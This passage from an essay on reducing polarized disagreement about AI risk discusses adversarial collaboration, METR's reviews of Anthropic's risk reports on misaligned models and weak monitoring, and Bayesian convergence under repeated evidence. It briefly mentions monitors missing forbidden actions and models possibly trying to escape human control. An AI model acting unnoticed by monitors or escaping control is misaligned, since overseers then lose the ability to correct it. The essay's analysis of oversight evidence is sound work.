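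Although nobody can approve an incident in advance, investigators could publish their questions, and what each answer would mean, before opening the logs. In the case of the stolen password, one question might be whether the monitor would have caught the same behavior on ten other occasions. A worried reader and a sceptic could each write down how much each possible answer would change their view.

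Adversarial collaboration goes further by having the opponents design the test themselves. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) concerns the tendency to overestimate how many faces in a picture belong to an ethnic minority. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the same group is also a minority where they live. Language models extracted each side's claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted possible experiments, which the researchers then refined. Two preregistered experiments showed that people do overestimate more in that situation. After the two groups saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

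The gap did narrow, and among people with professional reputations at stake. However, Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary collaboration or with only publishing the results, so we can't tell how much the AI or the collaboration contributed.

Other collaborations have had mixed results. Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income above a certain level, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023 they reanalyzed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as the referee, and agreed that the leveling off was real but occurred mainly among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. A large collaboration on two theories of consciousness, published in 2025, tested 256 people and got results that challenged both theories, but the theories' leading supporters did not give them up. The supporters had agreed on the predictions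 but not on how much a failed prediction should count against a theory.

The same problem arises with AI, where people often can't even agree on a test. Cotra (2026), who took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardized safety claims that outsiders could clearly verify or disprove. She also argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. If she is right, an adversarial collaboration would have to start with smaller questions, such as how often a monitor misses a forbidden action.

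A threshold set in advance can settle an argument only if both sides also agree on how to tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

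### Investigators both sides trust

When readers move apart because they disagree about a lab's honesty, as in the earlier worked example, an independent investigator could move them in the same direction. METR's reviews of Anthropic show what such an investigator can contribute. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) split its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act unnoticed and that the company had considered the right threats. This format helps opposed readers because they can dispute one claim without having to accept or reject the whole report.

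Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they disagreed about why, attributing the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

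A review like METR's, which questioned Anthropic's methods but affirmed that the risk was low, gives each side a finding it might not accept from its opponents. A worried reader who would dismiss Anthropic's reassurance might accept it from an evaluator that had just criticized the company's reasoning, and a sceptic who would dismiss a campaigner's criticism might take it seriously from an evaluator that had just agreed the risk was low. Mowshowitz (2026) reported both findings in a single heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, but other readers could easily quote only the one they prefer.

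The dispute over why the risk is low also matters for later models. Reassurance based on good safeguards may carry over to the next model, but reassurance based on the models being too weak stops being justified as they improve. Two readers could both become calmer about July's models and still disagree about next year's. Nobody has measured whether METR's review calmed readers about July's models or left them disagreeing about later ones.

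Readers also have to trust the investigator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. He argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

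These are reasonable objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, because friendship with Anthropic's staff would more naturally lead to praise than to criticism. METR (2026) had also found in May that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. A sceptic may instead suspect that METR's staff are inclined to see danger because their job is to look for it. That would make METR's criticism less convincing, but its agreement that the risk was low more convincing.

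The terms of access create another problem. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw much more private information, but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where the removals mattered.

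So the investigation with better access left outsiders with less of the key evidence to check. That is fine for readers who already trust METR, but it is unlikely to change the views of those who don't. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together, so more access can settle whether a company is telling the truth without resolving disagreement over what the evidence means.

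An investigator chosen by one side will have trouble persuading the other. A review by people from several camps, whom the company could not dismiss, might do better. State legislators did something similar when they relied on academics whom both parties trusted. Each camp could name one investigator, and the team could publish the facts all its members accept before arguing about what those facts mean.

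### When contrary evidence keeps coming

People who resist a little unwelcome evidence may still change their minds when they see a lot of it. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson tested this in 2010 with about 200 people, who followed an invented election campaign on a computer and chose a candidate. The researchers controlled how much of the later information about that candidate was unwelcome. A little unwelcome information made people like their candidate slightly *more*, but a lot made them like the candidate less. People also became more anxious as the bad news accumulated, which may have made them pay closer attention.

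The first part of this result looks like a backfire effect, which later research has rarely found, but the second part has firmer support. In *Learning Together Slowly* (2017), the political scientist Seth Hill paid people to estimate the chance that political statements were true, and gave them a series of hints whose reliability was known. Their estimates moved about 73% as far as Bayes' rule required. People learned more slowly from hints that didn't suit their party, but members of both parties moved toward the truth.

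A series of independent reports can bring two readers closer even when both respond to each report in the same way. Suppose they put the chance of serious danger at 70% and 20%, and each report doubles their odds. After one report they are at 82% and 33%, 49 points apart. After three they are at 95% and 67%, and after five they are at 99% and 89%, only 10 points apart. With enough reports their estimates eventually converge, because the more worried reader's estimate cannot rise above 100%.

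The calculation depends on both readers accepting that each report is evidence of danger, and on the reports being independent. A reader who thinks each incident is equally likely whether AI systems are safe or dangerous has no reason to change their mind, however many reports they read. Doubt about one lab's honesty applies to all of its announcements, so ten from that lab are weaker evidence than ten from different labs. Similar incidents at Anthropic helped convince Gary Marcus that OpenAI's carelessness could not fully explain the Hugging Face break-in.

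Repetition is also slow, and waiting for it is a poor plan if a later incident could be a disaster. People can use the other remedies on the first report.

### The remedies compared

The last column of the table covers only whether these studies tested the remedy on people's views about AI.

| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | Did the gap narrow? | Tested on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people to be fair | One small experiment, which found no benefit | No | No |
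| Considering the opposite | Moderate for judging evidence, weak for changing views | Not shown, though students who did it did not report moving apart | No |
| Affirming another part of one's identity | Weak, since later political studies mostly found little effect | Yes, when each side read a report against its own view | No |
| Paying for accuracy | Fairly strong for factual questions | Partly, though some of the gap was only in survey answers | No |
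| Endorsement by one party | Strong evidence that it influences opinion | No, it tends to widen the gap | No |
| Messengers who go against expectations | Moderate | Yes, on vaccine risks | No |
| Pairing a threatening finding with a welcome remedy | Moderate | Yes, on climate change | No |
| Conversation with a persuasive AI | Strong, but weaker if the AI seems biased | It can, if one side has further to move | No |
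| Debate between two AI systems | Promising but early | Not clearly, although accuracy improved | No, only on facts about science and technology |
| Judging methods before results | Good for reducing selective publication, little on opposed readers | Not measured | No |
| Adversarial collaboration | Mixed, and mostly single cases | Sometimes | Yes, with a small narrowing that may have had other causes |
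| Investigators both sides trust | Good reasons in theory, little direct testing | Not measured | In use, but nobody has measured the effect on readers |
| Repeated contrary evidence | Moderate | Yes, if both sides agree on which way it points | Only indirectly, through forecasters who changed their dates |
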